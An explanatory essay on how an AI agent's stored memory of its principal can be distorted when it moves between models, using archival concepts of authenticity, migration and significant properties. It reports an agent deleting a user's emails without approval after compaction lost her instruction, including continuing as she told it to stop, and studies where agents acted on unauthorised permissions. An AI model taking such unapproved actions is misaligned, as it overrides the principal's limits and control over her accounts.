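# Preserving meaning and authenticity when agent memory moves between models

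## What agent memory is and when it changes models

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a person or organisation, called its principal. It often works over many sessions and with access to tools such as email, a calendar or a code repository. Agent memory is the information the program keeps between sessions about its earlier work and its principal, and supplies to the model when new work begins. Much of this memory is plain text. It often outlasts the model that wrote it, and a later model then works from notes it did not write.

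An agent's memory has to be stored outside the model because a language model does not change as people use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a trained model as a function from an input to an output, so anything that has happened since training must be included in the input. Early chatbots worked this way, with software feeding the conversation so far back to the model in a hidden prompt. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Goyal and Ray (2026) point out in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* that replaying a whole history on every turn becomes slow and expensive well before it becomes impossible. Without stored memory, the agent starts from nothing each time. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that rediscovers the layout of the same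 codebase every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three memory operations. Formation selects what to keep from the agent's experience. Evolution merges new entries with old ones, resolves conflicts and discards what seems useless. Retrieval fetches entries when the agent needs them. The paper writes the agent's action at time t as a_t = π(o_t, m_t, Q), where o_t is what the agent observes, m_t is what it retrieves from memory, Q is the task, and π is the policy, in practice the language model, that turns these into an action. A different m_t can therefore produce a different action even when the observation and the task are the same.

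### What the memory holds

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) separates personal memory, which stores a user's inputs and past interactions, from system memory, which records the agent's intermediate reasoning and task by-products. The concern here is personal memory. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists what Claude keeps: the user's role and projects, the people and places in their life, their working style, and the state of ongoing work. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which describes ChatGPT's memory, adds instructions such as "don't bring up Stan again", constraints such as "I'm vegetarian", and facts that imply a preference. For example, a user who lives near San Francisco will want local suggestions for that area. So an agent's memory of a user contains facts, preferences, standing instructions and unfinished tasks. It may also contain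 permissions, which determine what the agent can do without asking.

These contents differ in how much they can safely be reworded. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) sorts stored knowledge into five types and gives each a tolerance for distortion. A constraint, which is a rule that limits what the agent may do, has no tolerance because any loss is unsafe. A procedure may be reworded if carrying it out still gives the same result. A belief about the world may change slightly in meaning. A preference may be summarized or merged with others, and the record of a past event may be deleted. Deleting event records makes sense for an agent short of space, but it is harder to accept in personal memory, because the event is often when the principal set a rule, and without the record nobody can check the rule's wording.

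A permission is valid only if the right person gave it. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar tool, which can establish that an hour is free but not that the user wants to book it. If the stored entry doesn't make that distinction clear, a later model will see what looks like the user's decision, when the tool only found that the hour was free.

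### Four forms of memory

Goyal and Ray compare four forms of memory in common use.

| Form | What the store keeps | What the model receives later | How content goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Every message and event in the original wording | The whole history, each time | The history outgrows the context window |
| Searchable chunks | The original wording, in short passages | The few passages that best match the question | The search misses the right passage |
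| Model-written notes | A summary in a model's own words | The notes | The model left something out or changed it |
| Records under a fixed schema | Claims in a set pattern, such as "project A – deadline – Friday" | The records that bear on the question | The schema has no place for it |

Transcripts and chunks preserve the source record, meaning the original conversations, files and events. Notes and schema records are distilled memory, which a model writes as a shorter replacement for the source record. The model has more discretion in free notes than under a fixed schema, where it fills in values. When writing notes, it may record that project A is due on Friday, combine the deadline with another note, or leave it out. In tests by Goyal and Ray, changing the writing model moved the accuracy of answers from notes by roughly ten points or more but hardly affected answers from schema records,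 though they had designed the schema around the events in the test.

Commercial assistants combine these forms. Claude can search a user's past chats and also saves its own entries by topic. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps, and the summary page that users can inspect may not cover all of it. In both products, a distilled memory can outlast the conversation it came from. Anthropic warns that deleting a conversation leaves its memory entries in place, and OpenAI gives a similar warning about saved memories.

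### Writer, reader and embedder

Three components handle a memory, and a developer can replace each one separately. The writer is the model that turns the source record into memory. The reader is the model that later uses the memory to answer or act. The embedder, used when the agent searches its memory store by meaning, converts text into vectors (long lists of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

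When the system saves a history for search, it cuts the text into chunks and stores each chunk with its vector. When a question comes in, the embedder converts it to a vector too, the database ranks the stored vectors by similarity to it, and the system passes only the text of the top few chunks to the reader. A developer can therefore swap the reader without changing the index, but swapping the embedder means converting every chunk again, because vectors from two embedders are not comparable. The database may not flag the mismatch. Both embedders that Goyal and Ray tested produce vectors of 1,024 numbers, so old and new vectors fit in one index, and searches still return results, but of lower quality.

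The distinction between a memory's writer and its reader has little practical effect while one model does both jobs. It starts to matter when the system is upgraded from model A to model B, because model B then reads entries that model A wrote. If model B also adds entries, the store contains the work of both models, and nobody can tell which model wrote each entry unless the system has recorded it.

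### When a memory migrates

A memory migrates whenever a different model begins to use it or it takes a different form. Usually, a developer connects a new model to an existing store. Goyal and Ray write that developers may switch because the new model is more capable, faster, cheaper or safer, or because the provider has retired the old one. Rebuilding years of memory after each change costs money, and the source record may be gone, so the new model uses the existing store as it is. The agent may then perform worse without any error appearing, because the service still starts and the database still returns results.

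The other common case is when a user moves to another company's assistant. This generally involves more parties handling the memory. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes a procedure in which the old assistant writes out its stored memory, the user pastes the text into Claude, and Claude extracts its own entries, which may omit personal details unrelated to work.

A company may also change the form of a memory while the user keeps using the same product. Claude's older memory was a single synthesis of a user's chats, updated every 24 hours; the newer one is a set of topics that Claude adds to during a conversation. When Anthropic moved users to the newer memory, those who thought Claude had forgotten something had until September 9, 2026 to export their old one. ChatGPT's memory has had three designs since 2024, and in the current one a background process rewrites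 entries as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went there in July 2026. Here the words had to change for the memory to stay true, so fidelity cannot simply mean keeping the text the same.

### Why an altered memory changes conduct

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes an agent's memory from the stored state of an ordinary program because memory serves as the agent's beliefs, commitments and goals, and the agent bases later decisions on it. Du similarly describes memory as a belief state, a term from decision theory for an internal summary of history that stands in for a world the agent cannot fully observe. The agent cannot observe its principal's wishes directly. It has only what the principal said, or a writer's interpretation of it. Memory therefore affects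 alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as the people it serves intend. If an agent's memory of the principal's wishes is wrong, the agent can follow it exactly and still act against the principal.

In February 2026 Summer Yue described how an agent lost an instruction she had given it about her email. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and had added "don't action until I tell you to". Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary so that work can continue. The summary left out her instruction. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces her account on his blog, with a screenshot of the agent continuing while she orders it to stop.

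In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident as an experiment. They gave an agent a similar request and rule, compacted its history into a summary once it passed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and then prompted it to continue without authorising any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the rule. The same model wrote the summary and acted on it, so a different model's unfamiliarity with the summary cannot explain the result. Moving the memory to another model would add that difficulty.

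Such a loss can go unnoticed. The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions, but in 47 of the others the agent happened to delete nothing, so its behavior did not reveal that the rule was gone. Even when the user restated the rule right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 sessions.

Prohibitions appear especially likely to be lost when a model summarizes a conversation. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) extracted 269 user-stated constraints from 44 real coding sessions and had a language model judge whether the next summary preserved each one. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the statements about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues reason that an agent can recover the goal from its own files,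 whereas a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. They also suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue, and it can continue without a prohibition. The sample is small, and a judge from another model family put the overall loss at 24.5%, compared with the first judge's 19%. That disagreement is probably too small to explain the roughly sixfold gap between the loss of requirements about what to build and the loss of the other two kinds of instruction.

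When a memory concerns permissions, the danger is that it gains authority its source lacked. Zhan and colleagues built pairs of histories that contain the same claim. In one, the user states it; in the other, it comes from a source that cannot authorise its later use, such as a third party's report or a suggestion the user never took up. They tested seven memory-writing methods on seven models each. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some unauthorised claims turned into apparent user facts, decisions or standing rules, and the remaining combination avoided this only because it recorded none of those claims. On average, this happened to 17.8% of the unauthorised claims. Agents that received such entries directly, with nothing to mark their origin, took the forbidden action about half the time. Over the whole path from history to action, where some claims dropped out along the way, the rate was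 16.9%. Such an entry can cause an action without being evidence for anything, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes of false memories generally.

One entry can also affect many later tasks. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that ordinary chat and Cowork, the company's agent for delegated tasks, now share a single memory, and that a correction in one file applies to every conversation from then on. An error in that file would apply just as widely, so a mistake that began with a passing remark in a chat could end up in a document the agent prepares for someone else.

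### An invented example

In an invented example, a user tells an assistant running on model A, "I'm thinking of leaving the firm next year; don't mention it in drafts for colleagues." Model A stores the entry "User is leaving her firm; values discretion." The company later replaces model A with model B but keeps the memory store. When the user asks for help with her team's work, model B reads the entry and drafts a handover plan for the team.

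Most of the damage happened when model A wrote the entry. It changed "thinking of leaving" to "is leaving", which turned a possibility into a settled fact. It also dropped "next year", so there was no way to tell when the entry might go out of date. The change to the second half of her sentence is worse. She had told model A not to mention her possible departure to the colleagues who would read the drafts. Model A inferred too much from this single request and recorded a character trait instead, which gives no guidance on what to leave out or from whom. In the terms of *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, a constraint with no tolerance for distortion had become a preference, which an agent may freely summarise or merge.

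The upgrade changed nothing in the store, and Model B received the entry character for character.

Model B then also made an understandable mistake. People who leave a job usually hand over their work, and nothing in the entry linked the need for discretion to the departure or showed that the team did not know. A more cautious reader might have guessed the link and asked her first, but no reader could have recovered the date or the audience from the entry alone. The plan may well be competent, and the user may learn of the problem only when a colleague mentions it.

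A different form of memory would have changed the chance that the instruction reached model B. A full transcript would have given model B her exact words, provided the history still fitted in the context window. With searchable chunks, the outcome would have depended on whether a request about the team's work retrieved a remark about leaving the firm. A fixed schema would have kept the instruction only if its designer had included fields for what to withhold and from whom.

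## What authenticity means for a migrated memory

Archivists judge whether a copy is faithful separately from whether its contents are true. An archive that holds a fraudulent tax return has to keep it exactly as the taxpayer filed it, because the fraud may be the reason someone asks for it later. In the invented example above, model B received model A's entry character for character, but the entry was still wrong about the user. An assessment of that migration therefore has to cover both whether the entry was copied faithfully and whether it was true.

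### Authenticity, reliability and accuracy

*Principles and Criteria*, from InterPARES, an international research project on preserving electronic records, defines an authentic record as one that is what it purports to be and is free from tampering or corruption. Proving this requires establishing the record's identity, meaning the attributes that distinguish it from other records, and demonstrating its integrity, meaning that it is whole and sound in its essential respects. A record may differ from its first version and still count as complete and uncorrupted, provided that the message it is meant to convey has not changed.

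A record's reliability depends on how its maker created it. In a 2008 policy framework excerpted in InterPARES Trust's *Citations*, Duranti, Suderman and Todd infer reliability from how complete the record's form is and how much control the maker had over the procedure that produced it. They hold the maker solely responsible for the record's reliability. Duranti (2001) had already linked reliability to the creation and management of records, and authenticity to their maintenance and preservation.

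A record is accurate if its content is correct. A clerk who follows a strict procedure and fills in every field can still mistype an address, so a record with every sign of reliability may contain an error.

Model A's entry read "User is leaving her firm; values discretion." It was authentic as a copy of model A's notes because the store held what model A had written, unaltered. Its reliability was poor because its form was incomplete, with no date, no speaker and no mention of who must not hear the news, and because no rule in the procedure stopped model A from recording a possibility as a fact. It was also inaccurate when model A wrote it. If the user does resign the following spring, the first half will become accurate, but that won't make it any more reliable.

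Whether a migrated entry is authentic depends largely on how the product presents it. If the product labels its store "notes the assistant has made about you", an unaltered copy of model A's entry is authentic. If it presents the same entry under "things you have told us", the entry fails the InterPARES definition even if the text is unchanged, because the user never said it. Zhan and colleagues traced unauthorised claims that turned into apparent user decisions, and those claims have the same defect. A developer can easily fix part of this problem by labelling distilled memory as a model's account.

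Reliability is harder to repair because it depends on how the entry was made, which is settled before migration begins. Model B can copy the entry, annotate it or give it less weight, but only the source record can supply what is missing. It is also unclear who is responsible for the fault. InterPARES expects a record to have an author, a writer and an addressee. Model A wrote the entry, but the user may never have seen it, and probably nobody at the company has read it. Under the framework, responsibility falls on whoever makes the record. For a commercial assistant, the most plausible candidate is the company that designed the memory system.

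### The record as a performance

Anyone who knows the language can read a paper letter directly, so an archive that keeps the paper has kept the record. Reading a digital file requires hardware and software. Heslop, Davis and Wilson (2002), in *An Approach to the Preservation of Digital Records*, built the National Archives of Australia's preservation programme on this difference. They divide a digital record into a source, which is the stored data, and a process, which is the technology that renders it. Together these produce a performance, such as a page on a screen. The performance ends when someone closes the file, and a new one begins when someone reopens it.

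Heslop and colleagues conclude that an archive must be able to recreate the performance. Their example is old nitrate film, which decays, so a conservator may copy it to videotape. This replaces both the source (film with tape) and the process (a projector with a video player), but the viewer still sees an equivalent moving image. A later performance can be authentic without the original source or process, as long as the essential parts of the performance recur. InterPARES similarly holds that an archive cannot preserve an electronic record as a stored physical object, only the ability to reproduce it.

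| | Source | Process | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office document | The data file | Hardware and software | The page on the screen |
| Film | The film stock | Projector and screen | The moving image |
| Agent memory | The text of the memory | The reading model and the software around it | What the agent does |

When an agent uses its memory, the software retrieves an entry and places it in the model's context window with the user's request. The model processes them together and produces an answer, a tool call or a question. The principal experiences this behavior and may never look at the entry behind it. The developer's standing instructions, the search method and the available tools also affect what the agent does with an entry. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, the old agent's action is π_A(o, m, Q) and the new agent's is π_B(o, m, Q), where o is the observation, m is the memory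 and Q is the task. Even when all three are identical, the two actions can differ because π has changed.

A developer might try to verify a migration with a checksum, a short code that software computes from a file's contents. If the old and new stores have matching checksums, m almost certainly has not changed, but the match provides no information about π_B. Giaretta, Matthews and colleagues (2009) point out in *Significant Properties, Authenticity, Provenance, Representation Information and OAIS Information* that checksums also cannot show whether content survived a deliberate conversion, such as from Word to PDF, because the conversion changes the file's bits extensively. The archivist has to compare the words, pages and emphasis instead. Digital signatures can identify a sender and detect alteration in transit, but InterPARES considers them insufficient to establish identity and integrity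 over the long term.

Heslop and colleagues describe a source as meaningless to a researcher without its process, but a memory entry is usually plain prose that a user can open and read. Reading the entries is still not a reliable way to check a migration, because the user's reading is a different performance from the agent's. A user who reads "values discretion" may remember the conversation behind it and fill in what the entry leaves out, which model B cannot do.

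### Migration, normalisation and emulation

Archives have three main ways to keep old files usable, and each intervenes at a different point in the performance model.

Heslop and colleagues use "migration" to mean converting the source from an obsolete format to a current one, so that current software can render it without special tools. However, each conversion may lose something, and the archive has to convert its growing collection again whenever formats change. The equivalent for agent memory is to have each new model rewrite the notes in its preferred form.

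Emulation leaves the source unchanged and recreates the old process, for example with a program that lets a modern computer run an old operating system. It preserves more of the original look and behaviour, but it requires skilled programmers and can raise licensing problems. It also makes records harder for readers to use. Heslop and colleagues imagine a researcher in 2050 learning DOS commands to open records from the early 1990s. For agent memory, the nearest equivalent is to keep the old model running.

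The Australian archive chose normalisation, which means converting each record once, on arrival, into an open format that no single vendor controls. It stores the result next to the original file and makes later conversions for readers from this preservation copy. Heslop and colleagues wanted few treatments because software can change digital material with little or no trace, and because testing a record after each treatment is costly and inexact. They kept the original file so that, if a future researcher doubts the converted record, the archive can repeat the conversion and compare the results.

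A normalised memory would keep its entries in plain, explicit language that does not depend on one model's habits, with the source record beside it. The verification step transfers less well. A file converter run twice on the same input should give the same output, so a mismatch indicates a fault. A language model that distils the same conversation twice may well produce two different sets of notes, and the difference does not show which set is wrong.

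Connecting a new model to an untouched store is none of these. It is like opening an old document in the latest version of the same word processor and hoping it looks right. InterPARES lists upgrading or replacing software among the moments when authenticity is most at risk, and the risk exists even when nobody has touched the data.

### How OAIS classifies a change

The Open Archival Information System (OAIS) is a reference model for organisations that preserve information over long periods. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), a body of space agencies, maintains the model, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes it. The third and current edition, ISO's *Space Data System Practices*, appeared in March 2025. In OAIS, the unit of preservation is the archival information package, which contains the content and a description of its history,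 context and access rights.

ISO distinguishes two kinds of change to a package. When an archive alters the content or its description to preserve the information, the change counts as a migration and produces a new version. Upgrades or improvements that preservation did not require produce a new edition and do not count as a migration.

CCSDS's *Reference Model for an Open Archival Information System (OAIS)* (2020), the public draft for this edition, ranks migrations by their risk of losing information. Copying the bits exactly carries the least risk, changing only the packaging around them carries more, and changing the content or its description, which the draft calls a transformation, carries the most. A transformation is reversible if a one-to-one mapping leads back to the original, as when text moves from one character code to another. It is non-reversible if nobody can guarantee such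 a mapping, as when a spreadsheet becomes a display file and loses its formulas. After any transformation, the archive should record which package and version it started from, what it did and why.

Many changes to agent memory fit this scheme. Copying a store to a new server does not change its bits. When a new model converts free-form notes to a fixed schema, or extracts its own entries from an exported profile, the transformation is non-reversible because no procedure recovers the old wording from the new.

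OpenAI's Singapore example is harder to classify. Changing "is going in July" to "went in July 2026" keeps the note current, which sounds like preservation. But unless the user confirmed the trip, the new wording adds a claim that the trip took place. Calling the result a new edition would be safer, because CCSDS advises that the earlier package may be worth keeping for its historical interest.

When model A distilled the conversation into notes, it produced what OAIS calls a derived package rather than a migration. An archive makes a derived package by extracting or aggregating information from other packages, and it does not replace them. Memory systems, however, often discard the conversation and keep only the notes. In OAIS terms, the system has then lost the content it set out to preserve and kept something closer to a finding aid.

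The draft also describes how an archive can respond when its readers change but its content doesn't. Every archive serves a designated community, the people who should be able to understand its holdings. What they already know is their knowledge base. CCSDS extends the knowledge base to a person's "proxy system", so the definition covers a language model that reads on a user's behalf. When the knowledge base changes, the archive can leave the content alone and add representation information, which is whatever the new readers need to understand that content. Giaretta and colleagues give the example of the number 12 in a data file, which could mean 12 degrees, metres or apples.

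A developer who changes models can use the same remedy. Suppose model A tagged some entries "soft" and treated them as open to revision. Nothing would lead model B to interpret the tag that way, but the developer could explain the convention in one line at the top of the store, without changing any entries.

A move to another company's assistant fits the OAIS definition of migration less well, because that definition gives the archive full control of and responsibility for every aspect of the transfer. When a user copies an export from one assistant and pastes it into another, neither company controls the whole transfer. InterPARES also asks for a chain of preservation, a system of controls that covers a record from its creation onward, but here the record passes through the user's clipboard, outside both companies' controls.

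### Three questions for judging a migration

The archival distinctions yield three questions about a memory that has moved:

1. Is this the same memory?
2. Was it a sound account of the principal?
3. Does the new model take it the same way?

Sameness covers identity and integrity. A developer can check it with checksums where the text should not have changed, and with provenance, the documented history of each entry, where it should have. Soundness covers reliability and accuracy, which the developer has to check against the source record or with the principal. How the new model interprets the memory is a matter of performance, so the developer has to observe what the agent does.

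A migration can fail on any one of these and pass on the others. Suppose a background process replaces a wrong entry with a correct one and keeps no log. The entry is now sound and the new agent acts well on it, but it is no longer the memory the old agent based its decisions on, and nobody can reconstruct why the old agent made them. Or suppose the store holds a user's exact words, "keep replies short", with the date. The memory is unchanged and sound, but model A took the instruction to mean a paragraph and model B takes it to mean a sentence.

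In the example of the user who might leave her firm, soundness clearly failed. It is less clear whether the reading also changed, because model A might have drafted the same handover plan from the same entry. If so, the migration preserved the agent's conduct perfectly, including the error. Any check therefore has to test soundness before conduct, because model B could repeat model A's mistake and still pass a test that uses model A's behaviour as the standard.

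Archivists might object to treating a model's conduct as separate from authenticity. InterPARES makes integrity depend on an unaltered message, and Giaretta and colleagues report that Wilson, in later work, used performance as a test of authenticity. On that view, a model that misreads an intact entry has damaged its authenticity. The objection is reasonable, but the faults have different remedies. The remedy for a missing log entry is better record-keeping, while the remedy for a misreading is a clearer entry, added explanation or a different model.

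### Where the comparison fails

The largest difference is that distillation involves interpretation. Model A drew a conclusion about a person when it wrote "values discretion", whereas converting a Word file to PDF may drop a font or a comment but does not produce a conclusion about the document's author. Archival methods mostly protect a record after it is made, and they assume that its maker was responsible for its content. With agent memory, much of the damage occurs when the record is made, so even a perfect preservation system would preserve the mistake.

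Agent memory also keeps changing. InterPARES requires a record to have a fixed form and stable content, and a store that the agent edits in every conversation has neither. InterPARES also expects a trusted custodian to have no reason to alter the records, but an assistant company has good reasons to alter its users' memories, because people move house, change jobs and correct mistakes. Reading a file in an archive doesn't change it, whereas an agent that acts on a memory may write a new entry about what it did, so the performance changes the source. A developer can recover some of the archival conditions by taking a dated, read-only snapshot just before a migration. The snapshot has stable content, and an auditor can compare later states with it.

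A third difficulty is that a model's output varies from run to run. Heslop and colleagues accept that different software may render a file slightly differently, but they can expect one program to display it in much the same way each time. In the email experiment by Wang and colleagues, the agent deleted emails in some of the sessions where the summary had lost the user's rule, but not in others. The summaries themselves differed between sessions, so the model reading them probably did not cause all of the variation. Even so, no single run can be treated as the definitive performance of a memory. The goal is to preserve how the agent behaves over many runs, and a difference between models A and B matters only if it is larger than the difference between runs of model A.

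Developers also replace models because they want different conduct. An archive aims for an equivalent performance, whereas a company that installs a more capable model hopes the agent will write better code and make fewer mistakes. The performance model can accommodate this to some extent, because Heslop and colleagues separate a record's essential characteristics, which archivists call significant properties, from its incidental ones. In their account, a document's words and emphasis are essential, while the toolbar of the program that made it is incidental. By analogy, an upgrade may change how well the agent drafts a letter but should not change whom it keeps a secret from. Someone still has to decide which characteristics are essential for each kind of entry.

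Because of these differences, the comparison provides a vocabulary for diagnosing faults and a set of habits, such as keeping originals and documenting changes, but not a procedure that an archive has already shown to work on material of this kind.

### Who decides what counts as authentic

InterPARES and OAIS treat authenticity as something that evidence can support or undermine. Heather MacNeil and Bonnie Mak, in *Constructions of Authenticity* (2007), argue that it is a social construction. In their view, communities and institutions decide, for their own purposes, what makes a thing genuine, and their criteria vary between fields and over time, so no property of the object establishes its authenticity alone.

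Much in the archival documents supports them. InterPARES treats a copy as equivalent to the original if an officer with the proper responsibility declares it authentic, which makes an institutional act decisive. Heslop and colleagues concede that determining a record's essence "is not a science" and involves archivists' interpretation. Giaretta and colleagues expect different curators to choose different properties to protect. They add that people may judge two copies with identical bits to be authentic to different degrees if one was handled more carefully.

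Relying on people's judgement does not make the result arbitrary. ISO defines authenticity as the degree to which a person or system accepts that an object is what it is claimed to be. Somebody therefore has to judge, but the definition requires that judgement to rest on evidence. The Australian archive records its decisions about essence so that later researchers can hold it to account. People may disagree about whether a date was essential to an entry, but anyone with the source record can check whether model A dropped it.

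For agent memory, the reply seems right about the evidence, and MacNeil and Mak's argument is most useful for deciding who should judge authenticity. The company that runs the assistant controls the store, chooses the tests and benefits if an upgrade appears seamless. If it alone set the standard, it could choose one that any working upgrade would meet. The principal has the strongest claim to say whether an entry describes her wishes, and unlike the subjects of most archival records, she is usually available to ask. If she changes her mind about leaving the firm, the memory should change too, but she cannot change what she told model A in the original conversation.

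## Deciding what must survive the move

Any migration that rewrites a memory changes something, so a developer has to decide beforehand which changes would count as damage. Archivists face the same decision when they convert a file to a new format. They use the term "significant properties" for the features that a conversion must keep. InSPECT (Investigating the Significant Properties of Electronic Content over Time), a British research project that ran from 2007 to 2009, developed a procedure for identifying them. InSPECT's *Significant properties and digital preservation* argues that an institution can show that its digital objects are still authentic only if it can "identify, measure, and declare" the properties on which their authenticity depends.

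### The InSPECT procedure

*The concept of significant properties* (Montague and Nicchiarelli, 2010) gives two versions of the project's definition. The later one defines significant properties as the characteristics that an archive must maintain so that people can keep finding, using and understanding an information object, and so that the object retains "its capacity to be accepted as evidence of what it purports to record". The earlier version referred to digital objects instead. "Information object" is the OAIS term for data combined with whatever a reader needs to interpret it, so the later definition protects what a file conveys while allowing the file itself to change.

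The definition covers both use and evidence, and a memory entry can serve one without the other. "User is vegetarian" is enough for an agent ordering lunch. But if a model inferred it from a single restaurant booking, the entry is not evidence that the user ever said so.

An evaluator first chooses a type of object, such as email, breaks it into components, lists their technical properties and works out what each property is for. The evaluator then lists the behaviours the object should support, meaning the things any user might want to do with it, and groups them into broader functions. InSPECT adapted this part of the procedure from a framework that John Gero developed in 1990 to help engineers design and redesign systems.

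Next, the evaluator studies the object's stakeholders, the people with an interest in it, and records what each group does with it. The evaluator then matches the two analyses and lists a property as significant if it supports a function that some stakeholder needs. *Data Without Meaning* (Knight and Pennock, 2009) compares a report sent as an email with the same report in a word processor. Both must keep their paragraphs, but the email must also keep details of the recipient.

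Finally, the evaluator decides how much loss is acceptable for each property, depending on what the object is for. Knight and Pennock note that legal records need a cautious approach, whereas a funding body may need only the intellectual content of research. The InSPECT team tested its lists on emails, audio, raster images and structured text by converting sample files and comparing the properties before and after.

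*Significance is in the Eye of the Stakeholder* (Dappert and Farquhar, 2009) defines acceptable values by expressing each requirement as a constraint, with a tolerance and a weight for its importance. For example, a line in the converted file may be up to one point thicker or thinner than the original, and a text must keep its sequence of characters but may gain hyphens. The paper also allows for properties that a conversion must attain rather than preserve. A memory migration might likewise have to add a missing date to an entry if the source record contains it.

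A requirement has to cover each property's value as well as the property itself because, as Montague and Nicchiarelli point out, an archive preserves the two together. If every entry in a migrated store has a date but the dates are wrong, the migration has kept the date property but lost the correct dates, which are what mattered.

### Nine properties of a personal memory

When a developer applies this procedure to personal memory, the object is an entry about the principal. Its components are the claim, who made it and when, how certain it was, any limits on it, its links to other entries and its earlier versions. Many stored entries contain only the claim, but the other components still belong in the analysis because the agent may need them and the source record often has them.

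Different uses of the memory depend on different properties of its entries. The reader model uses entries on the principal's behalf to draft letters, book travel, issue reminders and decide whether to ask before acting. The principal may want to correct an entry or find out where it came from, and developers trace faults through the store. Colleagues and relatives may receive what the agent writes, although they never see the memory. To draft for them, the agent has to know who may learn what. Reminders depend on dates and on whether the event has already happened. Acting without asking depends on whether the principal gave permission, and in what words.

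The table sets a test and a tolerance for nine properties. Each test compares the migrated entry with the source record, or with the old entry if the source record no longer exists.

| Property | Test | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording of instructions | Does the entry contain the principal's own words? | None for permissions and prohibitions; other instructions may change wording if they lead to the same action |
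| Stated or inferred | Did the principal say this, or did a model conclude it? | None: an inference may not become a statement |
| Planned or done | Is this an idea, a firm plan or a completed event? | None without new evidence that the status has changed |
| Date and validity | When did she say it, and when does it stop applying? | As precise as the original; "next year" should become a calendar year |
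| Conditions and audience | When does it apply, and who may know? | None: no condition may disappear, and no audience may widen |
| Certainty | Do hedges such as "might" and "probably" remain? | A hedge of similar strength may replace the original |
| Relations between facts | Which facts explain, limit or depend on each other? | Entries may split or merge if the links remain |
| Revisions | Can a reader find both the current value and earlier ones? | Old values may leave the working notes but must remain retrievable |
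| Deletion requests | Does anything the principal asked to remove appear in the new store, in any wording? | None |

The strict rows are those where a small change in wording can cause an action the principal did not want. They correspond to Knight and Pennock's legal records, while a record of someone's taste in coffee is closer to the funding body's research paper. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* made a similar distinction between constraints and preferences.

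Certainty has its own row because it is separate from whether something has happened, and an entry can record one correctly and the other incorrectly. "I'm definitely moving in May" is certain but still a plan, while "I think I paid that invoice" is an uncertain claim about the past.

The deletion row conflicts with some of the others. If a user asks the assistant to forget a former colleague, keeping the request verbatim would preserve the colleague's name. The store can instead keep a dated note that the user made a deletion request, without the content. OpenAI's example "don't bring up Stan again" needs different treatment, because the agent has to remember Stan's name to avoid mentioning him. A model that confuses the two kinds of request will either keep something it should have erased or lose a standing instruction.

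*MIGRO* (2026), which presents a memory system that successive models can share, reviews several existing systems that already store some of these properties. Zep attaches times to facts, MemoryLACE records when one entry replaces or contradicts another, and Hindsight stores facts about the world separately from beliefs that may change. Developers have therefore already built most of what the table lists in some form, although a given product may lack most of it.

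### What may vary

Most other features can change. The wording may differ, so "prefers trains to planes" may become "would rather travel by rail than fly". A new model may reorder entries, group them under different headings, remove duplicates or store them in another file format. It may also write at a different length, as long as the properties in the table remain.

Before letting a feature vary, the developer should check whether it carries meaning. Dappert and Farquhar illustrate this with three bank accounts that show balances of 300, 700 and 400. If the colour of the figures is only decoration, the total is 1,400. If red marks an overdrawn account, the total is zero. Order can also carry meaning in a memory store. Suppose model A always put the newest entry last, and two entries give different home addresses. Sorting the store alphabetically would remove the only sign of which address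 is current, so the developer should add dates before sorting.

### Testing the example

In the invented example, the user said, "I'm thinking of leaving the firm next year; don't mention it in drafts for colleagues." Model A recorded this as "User is leaving her firm; values discretion."

The entry fails the first seven tests. "Is leaving" fails two because it changes the departure's status and certainty. "Values discretion" fails three more because it replaces her wording, presents an inference as something she said, and omits the audience. The entry fails the other two because it leaves out the date and the link between the instruction and the departure.

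The last two rows do not apply yet, because she has not revised anything or asked for a deletion. If she decides in the autumn to stay, the store must show her new decision and keep the earlier thought retrievable, as the revisions row requires.

A version that passes might read, "In March 2026, user said she was thinking of leaving the firm in 2027. Her instruction: 'don't mention it in drafts for colleagues.'" This changes the grammar and splits one sentence into two, which the table allows. It is also about three times as long as model A's entry. Across a large store, the extra length uses up context window space, so a developer may reasonably accept shorter entries for lower-risk matters.

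Even the better version doesn't settle whether she would mind the subject coming up in a letter to a client, since her instruction covered drafts for colleagues. The table does not require the migration to resolve this. If her words are kept, model B can recognize that the instruction has a limit and ask her where it is.

### Equivalent histories

*MIGRO* gives a formal account of what a memory must preserve. Let R be a history, meaning the full sequence of what an agent has observed, and let 𝒬 be a family of questions that someone may later ask about it. (This is a different symbol from the single task Q in the earlier notation.) Ans(q, R) is the answer to question q that the history determines. Two histories R and R′ are equivalent for the family 𝒬 when

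R ∼ R′ if and only if Ans(q, R) = Ans(q, R′) for every q in 𝒬.

If two histories are equivalent in this sense, a memory does not need to distinguish them, because no question in the family would reveal the difference. Merging histories that are not equivalent causes a permanent loss. Let F be a procedure that turns a history into a memory without knowing which question will come. *MIGRO* proves that if F(R₁) = F(R₂) but R₁ and R₂ are not equivalent, no reader with only the question and the stored memory can guarantee the right answer for both histories.

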